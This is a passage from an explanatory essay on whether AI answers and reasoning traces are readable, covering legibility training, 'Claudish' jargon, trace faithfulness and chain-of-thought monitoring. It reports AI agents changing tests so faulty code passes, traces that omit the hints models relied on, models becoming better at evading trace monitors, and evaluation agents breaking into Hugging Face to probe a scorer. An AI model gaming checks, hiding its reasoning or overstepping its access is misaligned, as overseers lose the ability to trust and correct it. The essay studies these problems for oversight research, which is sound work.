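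Users are most likely to need the trace when they check an answer, but even then the answer itself often contains enough to check. With a month-by-month table of the debt, for example, the user can verify the total without knowing how the model found it. The trace helps when it records something the answer leaves out, such as "no interest mentioned, assume zero". If the trace is faithful, it would also help a user who can't judge the answer on its merits and wants to know what it was based on.

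The argument is therefore strong for readable answers but weaker for readable traces. Hardly anyone objects to readable answers, but the argument is still relevant to the dispute because training that ignores readability can make answers harder to follow, as well as traces.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Training a language model only to reach correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect at OpenAI, shortly before the company released its first reasoning model. The study trained models on school mathematics problems. These models had no separate trace, so readers would see the worked solution itself. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only for correctness as when judging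 solutions from less heavily optimised models.

The researchers then trained for checkability with two models, a large "prover" that wrote solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that estimated whether each solution was correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems whose answers they knew.

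In the debt problem without interest, a sneaky solution might divide £3,000 by £150 in several fluent steps and lose £300 along the way. Once the verifier has learned to catch such errors, it becomes less likely to accept any solution that could hide one. A helpful prover then has to write so that a weak reader can see that nothing is missing.

As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although no person had taken part in the training. This shows that a small model can stand in for a human reader, at least on problems like these. But people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same procedure can produce a model that is good at making wrong solutions look right.

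The helpful prover improved during training, but because its solutions also had to be checkable, it did not become as accurate as a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax". It directly measures how much accuracy was lost by making solutions readable, which DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with R1-Zero could not do. The models are now old, however, and school mathematics is unusual because the developer can look up every answer. The experiment also measured whether people could judge the solutions correctly, which is closer to what users need than whether they found them pleasant to read.

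### "Claudish"

Users of recent models complain about text that is addressed to them. They use the name "Claudish" for the English of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and of other agents that write like it. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", used in very short statements about complicated relationships. He built a translator from Claudish into plain English that received over a million views on X.

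Sullivan and Koller reproduce one of its translations, from the Claudish "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" to the English "Only owners can merge." To merge or land a change is to add it to the shared version of a program. The Claudish sentence therefore gives one rule twice, using different verbs, and a newcomer could easily take it for two rules. Although it sounds terse, it is three words longer than the translation.

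Xataka's *Ha nacido el "Claudés"* reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared reading Claudish to reading Shakespeare's English. Some of Claude's other habits are easy to read but still spoil the conversation. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, describes a bug report from July 2025 in which Claude Code asked whether it should delete part of a program. The user typed "Yes please", and Claude Code replied "You're absolutely right!", although the user hadn't made a claim.

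Users can ask for a plainer version, but each request uses more tokens. According to Xataka, programmers find it more worthwhile to learn the dialect. *Pairing with AI #2* describes another remedy, a standing instruction based on Simplified Technical English, which was developed for aircraft repair manuals, where a misunderstanding could be fatal. It reports that after a few days Opus 5 was "intelligible" and no longer invented jargon or switched between synonyms, the latter being the fault in the example about merging.

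This is one user's impression, but it counts against Jadhav's claim that only a new model can change phrases that come from training. It also suggests that Opus 5 could already write plainly and did so when asked. If so, some of the difficulty can be removed without making the model less capable.

### Measuring the difficulty

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for constructions that earlier experiments had found to slow readers down. These are some of them, with examples that the researchers collected from Claude models and others:

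| Construction | Example | Why it can be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | The reader gets no signal that a clause is starting |
| Noun turned into a verb | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The reader has to find a figurative meaning |
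| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |

The researchers collected chats, programming sessions and essays from fourteen models, nine of them recent and at or near the frontier. They compared these with roughly similar human writing: film subtitles for the chats, posts from a question-and-answer site for the programming sessions, and student essays for the essays. All nine recent models paired lifeless subjects with lively verbs and used rare word combinations more often than people did. In conversation, most of them also strung more nouns together, dropped "that" more often, and put words that depend on each other farther apart.

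Film dialogue is a poor match for a chatbot's advice, so the researchers added a second comparison. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. After translation, the recent models' text lost many of its difficult constructions, so simpler wording had been available. Machine translation tends to smooth out any text, but the older Llama models' text changed little, so smoothing alone can't explain the result.

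The most useful evidence about training comes from Olmo, a family of small open models. The effects were larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the base model, and larger still in the version trained to reason. Comparing stages of one family's training is cleaner than comparing models from different companies.

Clark and colleagues counted constructions and did not test readers. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) comes closer to doing so by predicting reading times for human texts and for rewrites by language models, using a program trained on records of people's eye movements. The predicted times for the rewrites are slightly shorter in total but longer per word. With invented figures, a person might read 100 words at 0.25 seconds each in 25 seconds, and a rewrite of 85 words at 0.28 seconds each in just under 24. On this evidence, dense writing doesn't necessarily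 waste a reader's time, but we can't tell from reading times whether the reader has understood as much.

### Writing for readers with a better memory

Clark and colleagues suggest that the density comes from training that rewards correctness in mathematics and code, together with a limit on how much text a model can hold. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) describes how they tested the second factor. They trained a small open model to turn simple descriptions of events into sentences, and took away some reward for every word. The model soon chose the shorter of two equally correct wordings almost every time, whereas people choose according to context. This is unsurprising, since the reward favoured shorter wordings, but the preference also spread to kinds of wording that had not come up in training. A developer who penalises length on one task could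 therefore change how the model writes elsewhere.

Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, gives a related explanation in IT之家's *Anthropic 工程师解释为何 Claude 写作变差*. He says that after Opus 4.6 the company concentrated on mathematics and code, and that the models also got a lot of practice writing technical explanations for other AI models. They learned to write for readers with far more working memory than any person has. Some rewards favour text that AI models understand, while others favour text that people understand. Kernion says that the more mathematics and code a developer trains on, the more it has to reward explanations that people can easily follow.

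In the OpenAI experiment, by contrast, writing for a machine made solutions easier for people to check, probably because the machine reader was weaker than the writer. OpenAI's verifier was much smaller than the prover, so the prover had to spell things out. A reader as capable as the writer can fill in missing steps and keep track of a dozen odd terms, so the writer doesn't need to be clear. Kernion doesn't say how capable Claude's machine readers were, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it agrees with the finding that brief traces from strong models are often of little use to weak ones.

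Anthropic seems to have reversed some of the drift. In Clark and colleagues' data, Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty, and for eight of these the margins of error did not overlap. According to Arena.ai figures reported by menow.fr, the average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.0, while the average response grew from 453 words to 481. Anthropic also says the newer model does better on several complex tasks, so, as with R1, if readability reduced performance at all, other improvements outweighed the loss. Kernion likes Opus 5.5's writing more than that of any other model since Opus 4.6, but doesn't claim it is better than Opus 4.6's.

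How closely a text resembles human writing is only a rough guide to how readable it is. *AI Tells* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, found that Claude's choice of words had moved closer to people's, while that of OpenAI's models had moved further away. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* reports that Graphite compared human and model articles on 9,974 topics, using a measure that is zero when two sets of texts use every word equally often. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 and GPT-6 Astra 0.109. But Graphite also had Claude Opus 5 grade the articles for "mannered prose", meaning metaphors and flourishes in place of direct statement. Astra's articles scored about 1.2 times as high as human ones, and Opus 5.5's about 1.6 times as high. Claude Opus 5 therefore judged Astra's writing to be more direct than Opus 5.5's, even though Astra's vocabulary was less human.

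### When users ask again

If dense text hinders users, they should ask again more often. Wang and colleagues looked for this in about 84,000 conversations about health and finance, nearly all with ChatGPT, from people who had agreed to share their histories for payment. They counted how often users repeated or reworded an earlier request, and how often users asked for clarification after an apparent misunderstanding.

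Neither length nor readability had a simple relationship with these signs. In both subjects, users repeated themselves less when short responses had a more varied vocabulary, but this advantage shrank as responses got longer. Trouble was more common when users wanted to compare options, have their own situation analysed or learn something than when they looked up a simple fact. This was true of learners even though they leave little of the decision to the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that comprehensibility depends on the user and the task as well as on the text.

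This is a good reason not to judge a model's conversability with a readability formula, but it is weaker evidence that readability doesn't matter. The conversations date from July to October 2025, before most of the models that Clark and colleagues tested. The study also can't establish causation, since harder questions may lead to longer responses. Most importantly, the two signs appear only when the user realises that something is wrong. The user who believes the card will be paid off in 20 months doesn't ask again, so this conversation would count as a success.

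### What people get from a trace

For traces, the most direct comparison of use to models with use to people is *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati. They took questions about which events in a short set of facts happened at the same time, and prepared four kinds of trace:

- R1's own traces, from attempts that reached the correct answer.
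- Summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by the smaller OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini.
- Explanations of the answers, which GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards.
- Short traces that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts, and which were correct by construction.

They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind. R1's traces gave the most accurate model in three cases out of four, the exception being Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. The researchers then showed each kind of trace to 25 people, who read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5:

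| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was it? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

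The traces that were best for training models were the worst for people. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve performance and writing separate explanations for users.

The ratings support this better than the training results do. R1's traces were in English, and readers rated them above the middle of the scale for how easy they were to follow. They were more tiring than incomprehensible. They were also wordy, which gave the small models more text to learn from and more tokens in which to work. Their wordiness alone could explain their advantage. Showing that readability itself reduces accuracy would require comparing readable and unreadable traces of the same length and content.

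The ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Readers gave the explanations 4.29 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations after R1 had produced the solutions. Readers could not tell whether an explanation was true, so they were rating how plausible it seemed.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked people which earlier step in a reasoning trace had influenced a later one, then compared their answers with what happened when the steps were altered. People were right about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They could read the sentences, but they were mostly wrong about how the model had got from one step to another.

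### Better decisions or more trust

A trace could still help people decide when to accept an answer. Ratings can't show this, because a person may like a trace and accept a wrong answer on the strength of it. An experiment has to include wrong answers and count how often people accept them. Even then the totals can mislead. Take an invented case in which users accept 70 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones without a trace, and 90 and 50 per cent with one. The trace has made them more trusting by the same 20 points in both cases:

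| Right answers in 100 | Correct decisions without trace | Correct decisions with trace |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 82 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 70 | 58 |

When a model is usually right, users who trust it more appear to have better judgement. The same users would do worse with a model that is usually wrong, or on the questions that a good model gets wrong, which are the ones where checking matters.

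Wang and colleagues cite one experiment that did look at wrong answers, in which Friedman and colleagues varied the length of explanations written by a language model. When the model's reasoning was incorrect, people detected the error more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones. So visible reasoning can help people catch mistakes. But these explanations were written for readers, and a raw trace is often much longer and contains false starts. The result therefore supports including a moderate amount of working in the answer more than it supports showing users everything.

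### The objection that readable traces mislead

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati et al., 2025) argues that traces resemble human thought but don't explain what the model does. A model learns from human text to sound like a person thinking aloud, and training that rewards only the final answer does not require the trace to be accurate. When a trace contains "wait" or "aha", readers naturally suppose that the model has paused or had an insight, and they trust the answer more than they should.

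The same research group's maze experiment, described in the previous section, is part of their case because models trained on irrelevant steps still found correct paths. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Apple researchers called such reasoning an "illusion of thinking" and that reasoning models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those medals show that the models can solve hard problems, but they don't refute the group's objection, which is about the models' accounts of how they reached their answers.

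Anthropic tested that account in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C, or a note saying that the answer was obtained through unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The other traces generally argued for the hinted option on its merits. They were also longer on average than the traces that admitted using the hint, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space.

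Together, these points make a serious objection to readable traces. A readable trace that leaves out the model's real reason gives users a false belief about what the model did and the feeling that they have checked it. With an unreadable trace, users can at least tell that they don't know what the model did. On this view, a developer who gives up task performance to keep traces readable is making users overconfident.

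A trace that doesn't mention a hint gives the user little reassurance that the model didn't rely on one. Suppose a model relies on a hint in 40 of 100 answers and acknowledges it in a quarter of those, or 10. The other 90 traces don't mention a hint, but 30 of those answers depend on one. For a user who sees no acknowledgement, the chance that the answer depends on a hint has fallen only from 40 per cent to 33. If the model acknowledged hints at R1's rate of 39 per cent, the chance would fall to about 29 per cent. An acknowledgement is still useful when it appears, because the user learns something true and can act on it.

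The argument that users need to be able to converse with a model still applies to its reply, which begins with the answer. A user can correct a stated assumption or check a month-by-month table without knowing how the model works. Even Kambhampati's group wants users to have good explanations.

For traces, the objection confuses readability with faithfulness. Claude's traces in the hint experiment were unfaithful because they usually left out the hint. Writing them in a code that people cannot read would not have fixed that omission, and it would have hidden the 25 per cent of cases in which the model did acknowledge the hint. The remedy for misplaced trust is to stop presenting traces as explanations, which a developer can do while keeping them readable.

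This reply answers the objection that readable traces are worse than unreadable ones, but it doesn't show that they are valuable to ordinary users. People find the traces tiring to read, misjudge which steps mattered, and can conclude little from what a trace leaves out. A patient who asks a model to choose between two treatments and can't judge its choice would benefit most from a faithful trace, but is also least able to tell whether the trace is faithful. References that a doctor could look up would help that patient more than seeing the model's reasoning.

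### Short forms that both sides know

Conversability doesn't require full textbook English in every message, because people who work together develop their own short forms. Someone who first describes a picture as "the figure with both arms up, as if dancing" may call it "the dancer" a minute later. The two people who need the expression will understand it, though an outsider might not.

Models can learn to form such conventions with people over several turns of dialogue. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, which Sullivan and Koller cite, Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated games in which a speaker describes an image and a listener has to pick it out from several. The training favored messages that were both successful and short. When the model then played with people, its messages became shorter over the course of a game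 and the people picked the right image more often. Training for success alone or for brevity alone did not produce this result.

The need for both goals helps explain where Claudish goes wrong. Clark and colleagues penalised the small model for length, but it had no listener who might fail to understand it. In Vaduguru and colleagues' games, using an abbreviation that the listener doesn't understand loses the game. Sullivan and Koller add that this kind of training can't lead to unlimited drift, because its purpose is efficient communication with people.

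Some users already treat Claudish as a shared convention. Deng says that once people know the style, they can understand an agent's output without repeatedly asking for a simpler version, and he has caught himself saying "byte-identical". Xataka mentions a startup founder who was thinking of asking job candidates to translate a paragraph of Claudish. Learning the dialect may be worthwhile for a programmer who works with one agent all day, but the benefit could be short-lived, since Jadhav says each verbal habit tends to disappear with the next release.

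Here the user has done all the adapting. In the image games, the players shorten a description they have both seen, so the listener knows where the short form came from. A chatbot constantly gets new users, so it has to begin with words they already know. After an hour on the credit card debt, the user and the model may only need to write "plan B", as long as the model can explain what plan B is if the user forgets.

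## Why overseers want readable traces, and whether training for readability helps them

A user who doesn't understand what the model means by "plan B" can ask it. This is harder for overseers (the developer's staff and automated monitors that look for harmful behaviour), because they watch far more work than they could discuss with the model. They also can't simply accept its explanations, since its honesty is part of what they are checking.

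Suppose a company asks a programming agent to fix a program that fails its tests, and the agent instead changes the tests so that the faulty program passes. It then reports, truthfully, that all the tests pass. If its trace contains "the bug is too hard, so I'll change the test", a monitor that reads the trace can catch the cheating. Korbak and colleagues mention misbehaving models whose traces contained phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

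### The argument and its weak points

Korbak and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, set out the case for reading traces in July 2025. In outline it runs:

1. The most serious harms an AI agent could cause take a lot of planning.
2. A model of the usual design can't carry out a long series of dependent steps without writing some of them down.
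3. It writes them in human language, using words in roughly their ordinary sense.
4. Training rewards the answer and ignores the trace, so the model has no incentive to keep bad intentions out of the trace.
5. A monitor that reads the trace can therefore notice such intentions, and the developer can block the action.

Premise 1 fails when an agent already has enough access to do harm in one step. For example, deleting a customer database takes a single command and no planning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst risks require planning, particularly those involving avoiding detection, but they call the general question open.

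Premise 2 weakens as models do more computation between one token and the next. Even where it holds, it guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the trace, and the incriminating part may be missing. Premise 3 fails if the trace's language drifts from ordinary usage, as it did when o3 began to use "watchers" for whoever might be grading it.

Premise 4 fails if the developer rewards traces directly, but it can also fail without such a reward. Developers read traces to find training tasks that a model can cheat on, then fix those tasks. Over several training runs, this may unintentionally favour models whose cheating doesn't show in the trace. A model may also learn that people read its traces.

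A second reason to expect useful traces, which doesn't depend on premise 2, is that models tend to write their reasoning down even when they could manage without it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from this habit and how much from necessity. The difference matters because a habit can disappear as soon as training or circumstances discourage it.

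Monitoring can still be useful despite these failures. A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be worth running if the developer can easily have the model try again. But a clean trace is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and it is weakest for tasks the model could do without a trace.

### What investigators could read after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

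A bare log of the break-in would probably look much the same with either motive. To tell the motives apart, investigators need text they can understand in which the agents discuss what they are doing. The motive also affects the remedy, since hiding the answers more carefully would not deter agents that want to understand the scorer. Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that the agents kept to a rule against social engineering (manipulating people to get access) but took other actions that violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. He uses this to show that training can instil a particular rule without the principle behind it.

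The incident is better evidence for readable records in general than for readable traces. The agents wrote many of these messages for each other, so they had to use language other agents could follow, whether or not their traces were readable. The records also explained the attack only after it was over. It took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. For its later Astra models, OpenAI set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

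### Readable text that misleads a monitor

A readable trace can make violations harder to detect. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security exercise in which AISI had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full trace.

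The trace may have supplied an innocent reason for an action that looked suspicious by itself. In the programming example, "this test is out of date" might reassure a monitor that would otherwise have objected to the edit. But nobody has established the cause, and OpenAI did not publish the number of records. AISI says that models from the same family may miss the same problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models on the full traces, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective. Exame mentions other research in which traces exposed problems that the actions alone had hidden, so this result is a reason for caution about one arrangement but doesn't establish a general rule.

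A trace can be monitorable without being readable, because a monitor only has to predict the behaviour. If developers had thousands of traces in a private code and knew which attempts had cheated, they could train a program to recognise the symbols that tend to come before cheating, even if nobody knew what the symbols meant. A monitor can also look only at actions, and OpenAI's evaluations suggest that highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough on their own.

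A readable trace can carry information that it doesn't state. Exame describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint the model used could influence the written steps even when the trace never mentioned it. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

Readable traces are still valuable to overseers because a person or a language model reading plain English can notice misconduct that nobody anticipated. A program trained to detect cheating on tests will probably miss an agent that copies confidential files, because its training included no examples of that. Readable traces also let a second reader check whether an alarm was justified.

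### A score for monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a way to measure monitorability. The researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them, of three kinds:

- In an intervention test, they change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, they use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of two theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
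- In an outcome test, they measure something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases that it passes)

The multiplication stops a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything. These invented monitors each check 100 attempts that cheated and 100 that did not:

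| Monitor | Cheating attempts flagged | Honest attempts passed | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Reads only the actions | 50% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Reads the trace | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |

A better monitor raises the score, and so does a model that writes more revealing traces. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the data and the code for the score, so other developers can run the same tests.

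OpenAI found that monitors that could read the trace did much better in almost every setting than those that saw only the actions and answers. Longer traces were easier to monitor. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline on average. But on tasks where the model could succeed with less reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

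A monitor can also get more text by asking for it. The researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint, and let it see its earlier trace. This improved monitorability, mostly because of what the model wrote in its new trace before replying. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less. A model can therefore reveal more in its trace than in its reply, which gives overseers a reason to want the trace even when they can question the model.

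### Paying for more text

The same study measured a downside of monitorability unrelated to writing style. OpenAI trained models of different sizes. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, used about a hundred times as much computing for the largest model as for the smallest. OpenAI then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers varied how long the models reasoned and compared those that reached the same average score on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces.

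A smaller model that reasons at length can do as well as a large model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor because it writes down more of its reasoning. It also uses more computing in total. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computing per token and solves a problem in 200 tokens, for a total of 2,000 units. The smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 2,000 tokens, for a total of 4,000. The developer uses twice as much computing and gets ten times as much text to check.

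OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax". The developer could instead have used the extra 2,000 units to let the large model reason for longer, which would have given slightly better results. The tax is thus a small loss of performance for the same amount of computing.

This developer changes how much of the reasoning has to go through the trace, whereas DeepSeek's language reward changed how the trace was written. The developer's approach gives the model no incentive to make its trace look good, but it takes longer. Users may not want to wait, and the study left the delay out of its comparison. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model did not fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

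### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Monitors given only the trace scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths. Monitors given everything also scored lower on Astra, but those given only actions and answers scored higher.

Most of the decline came from missing text. Astra wrote shorter traces that often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and it more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer traces of the same length from the two models, the gap mostly closed in three test environments and remained in two. On some programming tasks, Astra also described a workaround in milder terms than Sol did.

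One of the two lasting gaps was in a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". A change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its trace appeared unrelated to the change. Yet Astra cited the changed information in its final answers more often than Sol did. Its answers had become more open and its traces less open, which would help a user but not a monitor that reads only traces.

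OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than its predecessors when it had to answer without a trace. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside study, estimates that Astra succeeds half the time, without a trace, at tasks that take a person 7.2 hours, but the 95 per cent interval starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, so they were too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

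Astra had also become much better at following instructions about how to write its trace, an ability OpenAI calls controllability. This had risen along with the ability to work without a trace. OpenAI was still investigating why controllability had improved. It was fairly confident that it had not graded the traces directly to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not the cause. The conclusion about architecture covers only controllability, so it doesn't rule out that the looped design described earlier helps Astra do more without writing, which is the larger part of the problem.

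### "An Alien Mind" and its critics

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that monitoring traces had been OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment training works on new situations, and that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
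- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

He thought these problems might be solvable, partly by training monitors with access to the model's internal states. He still expected progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring.

Reports about Astra's design had already alarmed safety researchers, and Pachocki had replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides of this exchange had signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues fourteen months earlier. In it, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability and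 published the results in unusual detail. The dispute is mostly about how it weighed those results, since it released Astra despite the decline in monitorability.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical essay on LessWrong, argues that it is alarming that OpenAI relies on traces while admitting that they are becoming less dependable. Another LessWrong essay, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, disputes OpenAI's claims about what Astra cannot conceal and doubts that some of Astra's better behaviour is good news.

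In its defence, OpenAI said that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It had both models continue 54,218 real programming tasks in simulation, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. But if Astra is harder to monitor, some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. In an extreme case, the two models could behave equally badly and still produce about these counts, if the monitor caught all of Sol's serious misbehaviour and just under half of Astra's.

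That extreme is unlikely, because the monitor saw actions as well as traces, and OpenAI's examples of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, are mostly visible in the actions. Astra also showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Excluding those cases did not remove the improvement. So there is evidence that Astra behaves better, but it is weaker than the count suggests, and it would weaken further if monitorability kept falling. According to Zvi, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the newer model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Monitors could still catch particular attempts when they saw both traces and actions.

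### OpenAI's study of the causes

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. Pachocki was one of the senior researchers on the study, which Inc. Russia says covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers measured monitorability only indirectly, through controllability and the ability to solve problems without a trace.

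| Influence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text in pretraining | More ability without a trace |
| Some changes of architecture | More ability without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Data generated by models | Can increase controllability |

The findings fit the system card if its statement about architecture is read narrowly. Architecture may not have made Astra better at controlling its trace, but some architectural changes do make models less dependent on a trace. The role of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the earlier study, average monitorability barely changed over two large reinforcement learning runs, while Astra's controllability rose during its run.

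Wang, Low and colleagues call both stand-ins imperfect. Inc. Russia adds that in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. The researchers still expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. If they are right, language drift is only part of the threat to monitoring, because keeping every trace in faultless English would not help much if a model no longer needed to write down the important part of its reasoning.

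Pachocki has since proposed that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they have something like a successor to trace monitors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains that the limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On OpenAI's scale, which uses the logarithm of perplexity, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use a trace productively. OpenAI has seen transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8 and expects more between 0.68 and 0.7. Better prediction first made traces useful, but further improvement now seems to be making them less necessary.

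### Rewarding a trace for what it admits

A developer who is losing sight of a model's reasoning might consider rewarding traces that look good. The result depends on what earns the reward. Take four invented attempts at repairing the faulty program, all with traces in English. Passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0. One version of training adds a reward of 1 for keeping to English, and another subtracts 1 if a monitor finds the trace suspicious. With the formula from DeepSeek's method, the attempts get these weights:

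| Attempt | Outcome only | With language reward | With penalty for suspicious traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Changes the test, and the trace admits it | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1 |
| Changes the test, and the trace doesn't mention it | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1 |

The language reward makes no difference here because a trace that admits cheating loses none of it. The penalty for suspicious traces discourages openly admitted cheating, but it encourages silent cheating exactly as much as an honest repair. If no attempt in the group had involved silent cheating, the penalty would have worked as the developer hoped. Once such attempts occur, training makes them more common, and the traces look better but give the monitor less information.

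Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this kind of effect in 2025. In a talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak summarises their work as suggesting that training a model with rewards from a trace monitor makes its traces harder to monitor. A trace can therefore become more pleasant to read without becoming more informative, and a developer who judges it by its appearance will mistake this for progress.

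Grading traces to a limited extent during training may do little harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded traces while training some models, and after investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. These findings do not show that grading traces deliberately and throughout training would have as little effect.

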